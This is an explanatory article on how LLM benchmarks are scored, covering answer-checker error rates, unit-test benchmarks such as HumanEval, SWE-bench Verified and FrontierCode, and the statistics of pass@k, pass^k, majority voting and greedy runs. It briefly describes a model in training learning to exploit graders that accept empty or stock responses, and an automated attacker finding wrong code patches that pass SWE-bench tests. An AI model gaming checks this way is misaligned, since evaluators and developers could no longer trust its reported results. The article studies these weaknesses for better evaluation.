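A scorer that rejects correct answers lowers the scores, but it changes the ranking only if it treats models differently. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training, give a formula for the average effect of checker errors. Applied to a benchmark, it is

$$\text{measured score} = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,a$$

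Here a is the true share of correct answers, ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that the scorer accepts, and ρ⁻ is the share of correct answers that it rejects.

Suppose two models answer 80% and 75% of the questions correctly. If the scorer accepts no wrong answers and rejects 14% of each model's correct ones, the measured scores are 68.8% and 64.5%. The gap is slightly smaller, but the order is the same. If the scorer instead rejects only 5% of the second model's correct answers, that model scores 71.3% and ranks first.

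The Open LLM Leaderboard had errors of both kinds. Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models with Math-Verify on 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems. The average score rose by 4.66 points, but the gains were uneven and changed the ranking. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek models almost tripled because DeepSeek models usually put their answers in `\boxed{}`, which the old scorer couldn't parse. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking, followed by models derived from Qwen. On the overall leaderboard, the top four models kept their places, while many others rose by 200 places or more.

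The old scores depended partly on whether a model followed the format in its examples. One could defend this because a model should follow that format, but Hugging Face considers it a problem if you want to know how good a model is at mathematics. That objection is fair, since the name MATH suggests a test of mathematics, and few readers of the leaderboard would have guessed that it penalized boxed answers so heavily.

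A software bug can also affect the scores of only some models. In *About GSM8K Scores*, Weyaxi asked why some models' GSM8K scores on the same leaderboard were rising. The team replied that a bug had made the scores of about 150 models much too low.

Extracting the answer from a model's output seems to affect the score more than the symbolic comparison that follows. Gupta and Joshi cite a result that the extraction method alone can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points, compared with about 1% for symbolic comparison with Minerva. The two figures come from different models, so they are only roughly comparable.

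### Error rates of rules and model graders

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested checkers without a language model, using 4,990 reference answers rewritten in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. Any rejection is therefore the checker's error. Xin tested each checker only on the kinds of answers it is supposed to handle.

| Checker | Rewritten answers accepted |
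|---|---|
| String clean-up from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% |
| String match, then numerical and symbolic comparison | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, looking for LaTeX (default) | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, looking for plain expressions | 53.8% |

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the errors in Math-Verify's default configuration, and difficult mathematics caused very few. The second checker never rejected a correct answer that it processed, and all of its losses came from inputs on which it failed to return a verdict.

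These percentages don't measure how many points a model would lose, because real models don't produce the rewritten forms in the same proportions. They are also compatible with Hugging Face's results, because Xin tested answers on their own, whereas the leaderboard's old scorer often failed to find the answer in a full response.

The test also revealed the opposite error, in which a checker accepts a wrong answer. The second checker accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller. This is harmless for AIME, where no answer exceeds 999, but not for a benchmark with large whole numbers as answers.

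Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the precision and recall of three rule-based checkers. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that are accepted. On responses from a DeepSeek reasoning model, precision was above 99% and recall averaged 86%, falling to 78% on a harder set of problems. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the ground truth, and these agreed closely with human judgements on a sample of 1,000.

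Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve more of the complex problems, whose correct answers the rules often fail to recognise. A rule-based checker therefore understates the gap between the strongest models and the rest.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger figure. Of 226,000 responses that a popular rule-based checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct. Two language models had to agree before a response counted as correct, and a manual check of 200 responses found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, which is easy to confuse with the share of correct responses that were rejected. If a checker correctly accepts 800 of 1,000 answers and 38.5% of the other 200 are also correct, the true score is 87.7% instead of 80%. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the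 answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

Model graders can handle words and unusual notation, but they accept more wrong answers. In a comparison that Gupta and Joshi report on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, the rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. With these rates, the formula above gives 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502, so the grader would cut the gap between any two models by about half.

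Some graders also accept responses with no answer in them. In another study from the survey, Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols, such as a colon, or stock opening phrases as correct 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time. A model that tries to solve the problem will seldom submit such a response, so this weakness matters most in training, where a model can learn to exploit it.

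Newer graders do well on simple cases. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b as a grader on 273 constructed answers to AIME and MATH problems, including off-by-one numbers, numbers with leading zeros, and notation variants. The grader made three errors, all on empty answers, which a simple rule can catch. Real responses are messier than these test cases.

Rules and graders work well together because their weaknesses differ. Huang and colleagues combined them as Ho and colleagues did for reading comprehension, using a small model to check only the answers that the rules rejected. This raised recall by about three points and kept precision above 98%.

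### From text overlap to unit tests

Researchers used to score generated code mainly by its similarity to a reference program. A common measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short word sequences that two texts share. This works badly for code. Take one of the functions in HumanEval, which adds 1 to every number in a list:

- Reference: `return [i + 1 for i in l]`
- Wrong, but almost identical: `return [i - 1 for i in l]`
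- Correct, but written differently: `return list(map(lambda x: x + 1, l))`

Chen and colleagues calculated BLEU for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's early code model. The scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher. A list of equivalence rules could not solve this, because a task has far too many correct programs for the rules to cover.

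Chen and colleagues therefore argued for functional correctness, which counts a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests. A unit test runs the code on a chosen input and checks the result. They thought perhaps the best argument for this method was that software developers also judge code this way.

HumanEval has 164 problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Each problem gives the model the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. Chen and colleagues had the problems written by hand because the model's training data from GitHub already contained solutions to many published exercises. The harness runs each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage harmful code can do. A program gets credit only if it passes every test. APPS, another code benchmark, also reported the share of tests passed, but Chen and colleagues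 avoided this measure.

### What stricter tests did to HumanEval

Unit tests check only the inputs that somebody chose. In one HumanEval problem, the program must add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The problem's description gives three examples, none with more than five numbers, so a program that ignores everything after the fifth number would get all three right.

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to catch such programs. It has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, the additional tests lowered pass@k by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, and 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong.

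The ranking of the models also changed. WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama moved ahead of ChatGPT, although neither had beaten it on the original tests. The original tests had therefore inflated ChatGPT's score more than theirs.

Stricter tests can reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of MBPP, another collection of short Python problems. The original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended set rejected, but inspection found that only about half of those programs were incorrect. Some of the drop in a score under stricter tests may therefore come from errors in the added tests.

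### What "resolved" means in SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can make changes to whole software projects. Each task consists of a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code from before developers addressed it. The model writes a change without seeing the tests, and the harness then runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct change. The second group passes on the old code and is run again to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes.

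The tests come from the project's own fix, so they sometimes check for details that aren't in the request. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove tasks with this problem. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard benchmark in announcements of new models.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

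| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | The tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name the request doesn't mention |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | The request describes one bug, and the tests check the fixes for three |
| Other | 5.1% | |

OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. If no model could pass these, the maximum score would be about 84% for every model, and the ranking would change little.

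Some models could still pass the flawed tests because they had seen the projects' code or release notes in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, and in its reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of certain tasks or their fixes. Flawed tests therefore give an advantage to models that remember more. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, a gain small enough to come from either memory or skill.

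Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI runs only the 484 of 500 tasks that it could validate on its own computers, so its scores cover a slightly different set of tasks from the full benchmark.

The tests can also accept wrong code. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker searched for changes that were known to be wrong but passed the tests, and found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Ordinary models aren't searching for such changes, so they probably pass with wrong code less often.

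### Whether a maintainer would merge the code

Code can pass every test and still be rejected by a project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied code changes that AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written and that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Maintainers would have rejected about half of them, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents had no chance to revise their changes after feedback, as a human developer could, so METR treats the result as a warning about how to read the scores and does not claim that it shows a fundamental limit of the models.

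FrontierCode judges a solution by whether a project's maintainer would accept it. The benchmark comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading rules (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A solution scores zero if it fails any blocker, a rule that a maintainer would insist on before accepting the change. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the rules that it satisfies.

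A solution that works but fails a blocker, for example by changing files it didn't need to change, scores 0. One that satisfies every blocker but misses style rules worth 20% of the total weight scores 0.8. Because FrontierCode averages these scores, a result of 45% doesn't mean that 45% of tasks were solved, as it does on SWE-bench. Lu and colleagues also report a pass rate, the share of solutions that satisfy every blocker, which is closer to SWE-bench's "resolved".

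Unit tests still check whether the code works. If a valid solution uses a different function name from the one the tests expect, a language model can adapt the tests so that they don't wrongly reject it. The harness also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail to show that they detect the problem. Another language model reviews the quality of the code, which reintroduces the risk of grader errors.

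In one task, the choice of criterion determines whether a solution counts as correct. The task requires a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, for all warnings in a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for only the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user would see the same text, so the solution would have passed a test of the program's output. However, it fails a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

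Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in related code, the agent should fix both.

| Model | Score on 1.1 (%) | Score on 2.0 (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
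| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

The top two models kept their places, while SWE-2 fell from third to sixth. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 10.7 to 27.8 points. Cognition changed the tasks and the grading rules at the same time, so the scores can't show how much of these changes came from the stricter criterion.

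Outsiders also have few ways to check the grading. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than other leading benchmarks, but elsewhere in the announcement the figure covers only wrongly accepted solutions and the comparison is only with SWE-bench Pro. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent the contamination that damaged SWE-bench Verified, where models could train on the tasks, but this also prevents independent audits that could expose flawed rules. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info".

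## What pass@1, pass@k, majority vote and pass^k estimate

Once the scorer has marked every attempt, the evaluator still has to turn several marks per question into one score. The starting point is a question's success probability p, the chance that one sampled attempt is correct for a given model, prompt and decoding setting. If the attempts are independent, three of the metrics follow from p alone:

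$$\text{pass@1} = p \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The benchmark score is the average of this probability over questions. The majority vote score can't be computed from p alone, as explained below.

Chen and colleagues' paper on Codex shows three HumanEval problems with the success probabilities of their largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. The formulas give:

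| Problem | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.349 |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Decode a simple cipher | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 | 0.000 |
| Average | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 | 0.116 |

Readers can't work out pass@10 from a published pass@1. Putting the average pass@1 of 0.358 into the formula gives 0.988, far above the correct 0.631, because the formula applies to each question separately and hard questions often remain unsolved after ten attempts.

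Each attempt must also be a separately generated output. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on the reliability and security of AI-written code, criticises evaluations that count a single program's test cases as separate attempts. A program that passes seven of its ten tests is one failed attempt, and is weak evidence of what the model would write next time.

### Estimating pass@k from n attempts

Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate these quantities from a limited number of attempts. The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to generate exactly k attempts per question and check whether any is correct. This estimate is right on average but noisy, since each question contributes only a 0 or a 1.

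Chen and colleagues instead generated n attempts per question, with n at least as large as k (they used 200), and counted the c correct ones. They then calculated the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain at least one correct attempt. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) of these sets contain only failures, so the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

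If there are fewer than k failures, every set contains a correct attempt and the estimate is 1.

The estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions equals the true pass@k. The reason is that any k of the n attempts are themselves k independent attempts, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over all the sets leaves this expected value unchanged. The algebra confirms it. Write q for the chance that an attempt fails, 1 − p. The number of correct attempts c follows a binomial distribution, and because C(n, j) · C(n − j, k) / C(n, k) = C(n − k, j), the expected share of sets with only failures is

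$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]=q^k\sum_{j=0}^{n-k}\binom{n-k}{j}\,p^j\,q^{\,n-k-j}=q^k$$

The sum covers a complete set of binomial probabilities, which add up to 1.

Putting the observed success rate c/n in place of p in 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average when k is greater than 1. For example, if p is 0.5, the true pass@2 is 0.75, but the estimate from two attempts averages 0.625.

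| Correct attempts | Chance | Unbiased estimator | Naive formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The naive formula goes wrong when one attempt succeeds and the other fails, because it corresponds to drawing attempts with replacement, which allows the same failure to be drawn twice. More generally, the curve 1 − (1 − x)^k flattens as x rises, so an observed rate that is too low lowers the estimate by more than an equally large error in the other direction raises it.

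pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a question succeed. Its unbiased estimator is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where n is the number of attempts sampled and c is the number that are correct. If 3 of 10 attempts are correct, the estimate of pass^2 is C(3, 2) / C(10, 2) = 3/45, or about 0.07.

| Metric | Unbiased estimator | Naive formula |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 3/10 = 0.300 | 0.300 |
| pass@5 | 1 − 21/252 = 0.917 | 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832 |
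| pass^2 | 3/45 = 0.067 | 0.3² = 0.090 |

For pass^k the naive formula errs upwards, because the curve x^k gets steeper as x rises.

Chen and colleagues found that the gap for pass@k does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. With the naive formula, a model can seem better just because the evaluator ran more attempts. The unbiased estimator avoids this, but it is defined only when n is at least k. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that evaluators have to extrapolate with a statistical model when k is larger than n.

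### Pass@1 from many attempts

With k = 1, the unbiased estimator reduces to c/n, the share of attempts that are correct. Its expected value is p for any n, so n affects only the precision. "Pass@1 with 64 samples" is an average over 64 attempts, which some papers call avg@64. Readers can easily mistake it for the best of 64.

The gain in precision can be large. On a benchmark of 30 questions that each have a success probability of 0.5, the standard error from sampling is 9.1 percentage points with one attempt per question, 2.3 points with 16 and 1.1 points with 64. More attempts don't reduce the uncertainty from having only 30 questions. All of this applies to sampled attempts, since a single greedy attempt estimates a different quantity.

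### Why pass@k needs a temperature

Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100, according to the Codex paper's abstract, though the paper's results table gives 72.3% for 100 attempts. The best temperature for one attempt is usually too low for 100.

The three-token example from the start shows why. Take two versions of the France question. In one, Paris has the highest logit, and in the other, Lyon does and Paris comes second. These are the average scores over the two:

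| Temperature | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.492 | 0.856 |
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.970 |

At temperature 0, repeating the attempts doesn't change the score, because the model gives the same answer each time. A higher temperature somewhat lowers accuracy on a question where the model ranks the correct answer first, but it lets the model sometimes give the correct answer on a question where that answer ranks second. This can raise pass@10, which counts a question as solved if at least one of ten attempts is correct.

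Two scores for the same model can come from very different temperatures. For the 679-million-parameter Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. For Codex-S, a version with further training on standalone functions, Chen and colleagues used 0 for pass@1 and 1 for pass@100. On the APPS benchmark, they used 0.6 for every k and noted that a lower temperature could have improved pass@1.

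A pass@k score is incomplete without its sampling temperature, because the evaluator may have tuned the temperature for that k, for another k, or not at all.

### When voting helps and when it hurts

The result of a majority vote, also called self-consistency, depends on both p and how the wrong answers are spread. Suppose a model gets a question right in 40% of samples. If three wrong answers share the remaining 60% equally, a vote over many samples will almost always pick the right answer, because each wrong one gets only about 20%. If a single wrong answer takes the whole 60%, the vote will almost always pick that answer instead.

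| Attempts | Three wrong answers at 20% each | One wrong answer at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 3 (ties broken at random) | 0.448 | 0.352 |
| Very many | 1 | 0 |

With enough attempts, majority vote almost always selects the model's most probable answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) states as a theorem that if some wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the vote's accuracy approaches zero as the number of attempts grows. In its experiments on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, accuracy fell beyond 15 attempts.

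*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) showed that the two effects together can make a benchmark score rise and then fall as the number of votes grows. For example, a model might have a success probability of 0.85 on 40% of a benchmark's yes-or-no questions and 0.45 on the rest. Its expected score is 61.0% with one attempt and 63.1% with a vote of three, because accuracy on the easier questions improves quickly. With very many attempts, the score falls toward 40%, because the vote gets nearly every harder question wrong.

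*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting hurts on GPQA Diamond, using 64 attempts per question from two small models at temperature 0.7.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one attempt | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowers accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |

Voting raised both models' average accuracy but lowered accuracy on most questions. The worst-affected question lost 47 percentage points, and a few gained as much as 66 or 70. The share of questions harmed overstates the damage because it includes any loss, however small. A question that a model gets right 3% of the time counts as harmed if voting reduces its accuracy to zero. Both models are also weak on this benchmark, where guessing gives 25%. A model whose most probable answer is usually right would lose accuracy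 on far fewer questions.

Agreement between attempts was a poor sign of correctness. On the questions where each model's attempts agreed most, the most frequent answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

Voting can also change which model ranks first. If one model has a success probability of 0.40 with its errors spread evenly over three wrong answers, and another has 0.45 with a single wrong answer at 0.55, the second leads on pass@1 but the first leads on majority vote given enough attempts. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) reports such a reversal with real models. Comparing one model's voted score (often labelled cons@64 for 64 attempts) with another's pass@1 is therefore not like for like, and some such comparisons have led to public disputes.

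### One answer, a checker, or an agent

Pass@1 fits the ordinary case where a user asks once and gets one answer. Pass@k fits a system that can make many attempts and recognise a correct one. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result when an oracle with access to the unit tests picks the best of k attempts.

How much of the gain from pass@1 to pass@k a real system can achieve depends on its checker. Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt and 77.5% when unit tests were used to pick from 100 attempts. Without the tests, Chen and colleagues picked the program with the highest average log-probability per token, which solved 44.5% and achieved only about a sixth of the possible gain.

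A partial checker can do much better. Problems in APPS come with three examples of inputs and outputs, which a programmer would also see. Codex's pass@1 on the introductory problems was 4.1%. When Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 programs per problem and kept only those that passed the three examples, pass@1 among the remaining programs was 22.8%, close to the unfiltered pass@1000 of 25.0%. For tasks of this kind, a user can get a success rate close to pass@k.

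*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for tasks such as issuing refunds or changing flights, where an agent usually gets only one attempt. The benchmark, usually written tau-bench, has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model and uses software tools to look up and change orders or bookings. An attempt succeeds only if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer all the required information.

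GPT-4o, the best model at the time, succeeded in 61.2% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If its chance of success were 61.2% on every task, pass^8 would be about 2%. The agent's failures must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, while it solves others nearly every time. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so much of the variation probably came from the customer's wording.

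Newer models still show the gap. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 19 models five times on 467 tasks that involve long chains of calls to software services. Pass@5 ranged from 85.4% to 92.3%, while pass^5 ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%, so the models differed mainly in how consistently they solved the tasks. The strongest models lost 1.8 to 3.8 points between pass@1 and pass^5, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 26.3. On the coding tasks of *SWE Atlas* (2026), pass@3 was two to three times pass^3.

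The choice of metric also changes the ranking. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.9%, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra was fifth on pass@1 but second on pass^20, at 46.9%. These pass^20 scores are probably somewhat too high, because the paper uses a plug-in estimator, which raises each task's observed success rate to the kth power. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts adds 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 to the total, whereas the unbiased estimator would add 0.

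### The Bayesian proposal and the case for pass@k

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Pass@k* that evaluators should stop ranking models by pass@k because the rankings are unstable when there are few attempts. They propose a Bayesian estimate of each question's success probability, p. The method starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After c correct attempts out of N, the mean of the updated distribution is (c + 1)/(N + 2), or 0.333 for 3 correct out of 10.

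Averaged over all questions, the Bayesian score μ is a simple function of a, the ordinary average accuracy:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N+2}+\frac{N}{N+2}\,a$$

Since a is just pass@1 from N attempts, the Bayesian score ranks models in exactly the same order as pass@1 when all of them have the same N. What the method adds is a formula for the uncertainty. With M questions and m_i as the Bayesian estimate for question i, the variance is

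$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{M^2(N+3)}\sum_{i=1}^{M} m_i(1-m_i)$$

For 30 questions with 3 correct attempts out of 10 on each, σ is 2.4 percentage points. To compare two models, the evaluator divides the difference between their scores by the square root of the sum of their variances. If the result is below 1.645, which corresponds to 95% confidence in the order, the models share a rank. The method can also handle partial credit and use results from an older version of a model as the prior. In simulations, this prior helped when there were few new attempts, but too much old data made the ranking worse later on.

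The Bayesian score itself is a poor replacement for pass@1 in a results table. With one attempt per question, a model scores 33% if it gets every question wrong and 67% if it gets every question right. The ranking can also change if N differs between models. A model with 90% accuracy from one attempt per question scores 63.3%, below the 69.5% of a model with 70% accuracy from 80 attempts.

Hariri and colleagues tested the method on four sets of competition problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and the Brown University Math Olympiad (BrUMO). They made 80 attempts per question and measured how many attempts it took for the ranking of 11 models to match the final ranking and stop changing.

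| Benchmark | Bayesian score | Best pass@k (k = 2, 4 or 8) |
|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 44.2 attempts | 69.5 attempts |
| BrUMO 2025 | 27.1 attempts | 48.5 attempts |

On AIME 2025, even the Bayesian ranking did not stabilize within 80 attempts. With 20 models instead of 11, it did not stabilize on any of the four benchmarks. In a simulation with known success probabilities, an evaluator would need about 199 attempts per question to separate two models with true scores of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions at 95% confidence.

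The comparison is somewhat unfair to pass@k because the "final" ranking is the Bayesian ranking after 80 attempts, which is the same as the pass@1 ranking. Pass@k estimates a different quantity, so it may never reach that order, however precisely an evaluator measures it. In the simulation, all the methods eventually agreed, but pass@k was slower because its variance is higher. The results are a good reason not to use pass@k as a stand-in for pass@1. They don't show that it is a bad measure of how often a model finds a correct answer within k attempts, which is what a developer with a reliable checker needs to know.

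Researchers also use pass@k to study training. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) reports it because it credits correct solutions that a model finds only rarely, which have little effect on pass@1. The paper recommends values of k between 2 and 32, since a very large k mostly gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proves that as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of questions that the model has any chance of answering correctly. On multiple-choice tests, pass@k approaches this limit quickly. With four options, random guessing has a pass@10 of 94%.

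Other metrics set the required number of successes between one and k. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes G-Pass@k, the probability that at least a chosen share of k attempts is correct. It equals pass@k when the share is just above zero and pass^k when the share is 100%. If evaluators publish how many of the n attempts at each question were correct, readers can calculate any of these metrics for k up to n. To calculate a majority vote, readers would also need the answers.

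## What a single greedy run measures

Many scores labeled "pass@1" come from a single greedy run, which measures something different from an average over sampled attempts. Greedy decoding also removes less of the uncertainty in a score than many researchers assume.

### One output or all of them

Let p_i be the probability that a sampled attempt at question i is correct. Let g_i be 1 if the greedy answer to that question is correct and 0 if it is not. Over N questions, the two scores are

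$$\text{sampled pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{greedy score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

The value of p_i depends on every answer the model might give, weighted by its probability, while g_i depends on a single output. As the first section showed, that output isn't always the model's most probable answer, which can lower the greedy score.

Suppose a model is asked how many apples are in five bags of seven. It starts its solution with "Add" with probability 0.6 and with "Multiply" with probability 0.4. After "Add" it answers 12 or 13 equally often, so each has a probability of 0.3. After "Multiply" it always answers 35, which makes 35 the most probable answer, at 0.4. Greedy decoding never reaches 35 because it starts with "Add". The greedy score on this question is 0, sampled pass@1 is 0.4, and a majority vote over very many attempts would score 1.

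### A reversal on ten questions

The two scores can rank models in opposite orders. Take a benchmark of ten questions and two models.

| | Chance that a sampled attempt is correct | Greedy answer | Greedy score | Sampled pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 on all ten | Right on all ten | 100% | 60% |
| Model B | 0.95 on eight, 0.2 on two | Right on the eight | 80% | 80% |

Model A leads by 20 points under greedy decoding and trails by 20 points under sampling. Greedy decoding in effect rounds each of A's probabilities up from 0.6 to 1. It rounds eight of B's probabilities up by 0.05 and two down by 0.2, which leaves B's score unchanged.

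Both scores are correct. A company that runs its product at temperature 0 should choose A, and one that samples should choose B. Measured gaps between greedy and sampled scores are usually much smaller than in this example, but they can still change the order of a leaderboard's top models, which are often only a point or two apart.

### Which questions and which attempts

Chance affects a sampled score in two ways. The benchmark's creators could have picked other questions of the same kind, and the model could have given other answers to the questions they did pick. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, separate the two. For n questions with k attempts each, the variance of the score is

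$$\text{Var} = \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}_{\text{choice of questions}} + \underbrace{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)-\sigma^2}{nk}}_{\text{draw of attempts}}$$

Here μ is the average success probability and σ² is its variance between questions. More attempts shrink only the second term.

Greedy decoding removes the second term, because the model draws nothing at random. It also changes the first term, because each question's success probability is now either 0 or 1. For a greedy score g, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

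$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{g(1-g)}{n}}$$

A score of 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 2.8 points, and a score of 50% on 30 questions has a standard error of 9.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, which is 5.6 points for the first score and 17.9 points for the second.

With one sampled attempt per question, the two terms of the variance add up to μ(1 − μ)/n, which is the same formula. A greedy run is therefore no more precise than a single sampled run with the same score. But the evaluator can reduce the error of the sampled score by collecting more attempts, whereas repeating a greedy run adds no information.

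Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case with true/false questions on which the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variances per question are as follows:

| | From the choice of questions | From the draw of attempts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled attempt | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Four sampled attempts | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/8 |
| Greedy | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

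Greedy decoding triples the part of the variance that more attempts cannot reduce. It can also shift the average score. If the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions, sampled pass@1 is 66.7% but the greedy score is 75%. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature. When the answer is a single token, the evaluator can use the probability of the correct token as the score, which removes the noise from sampling attempts without rounding the probability to 0 or 1.

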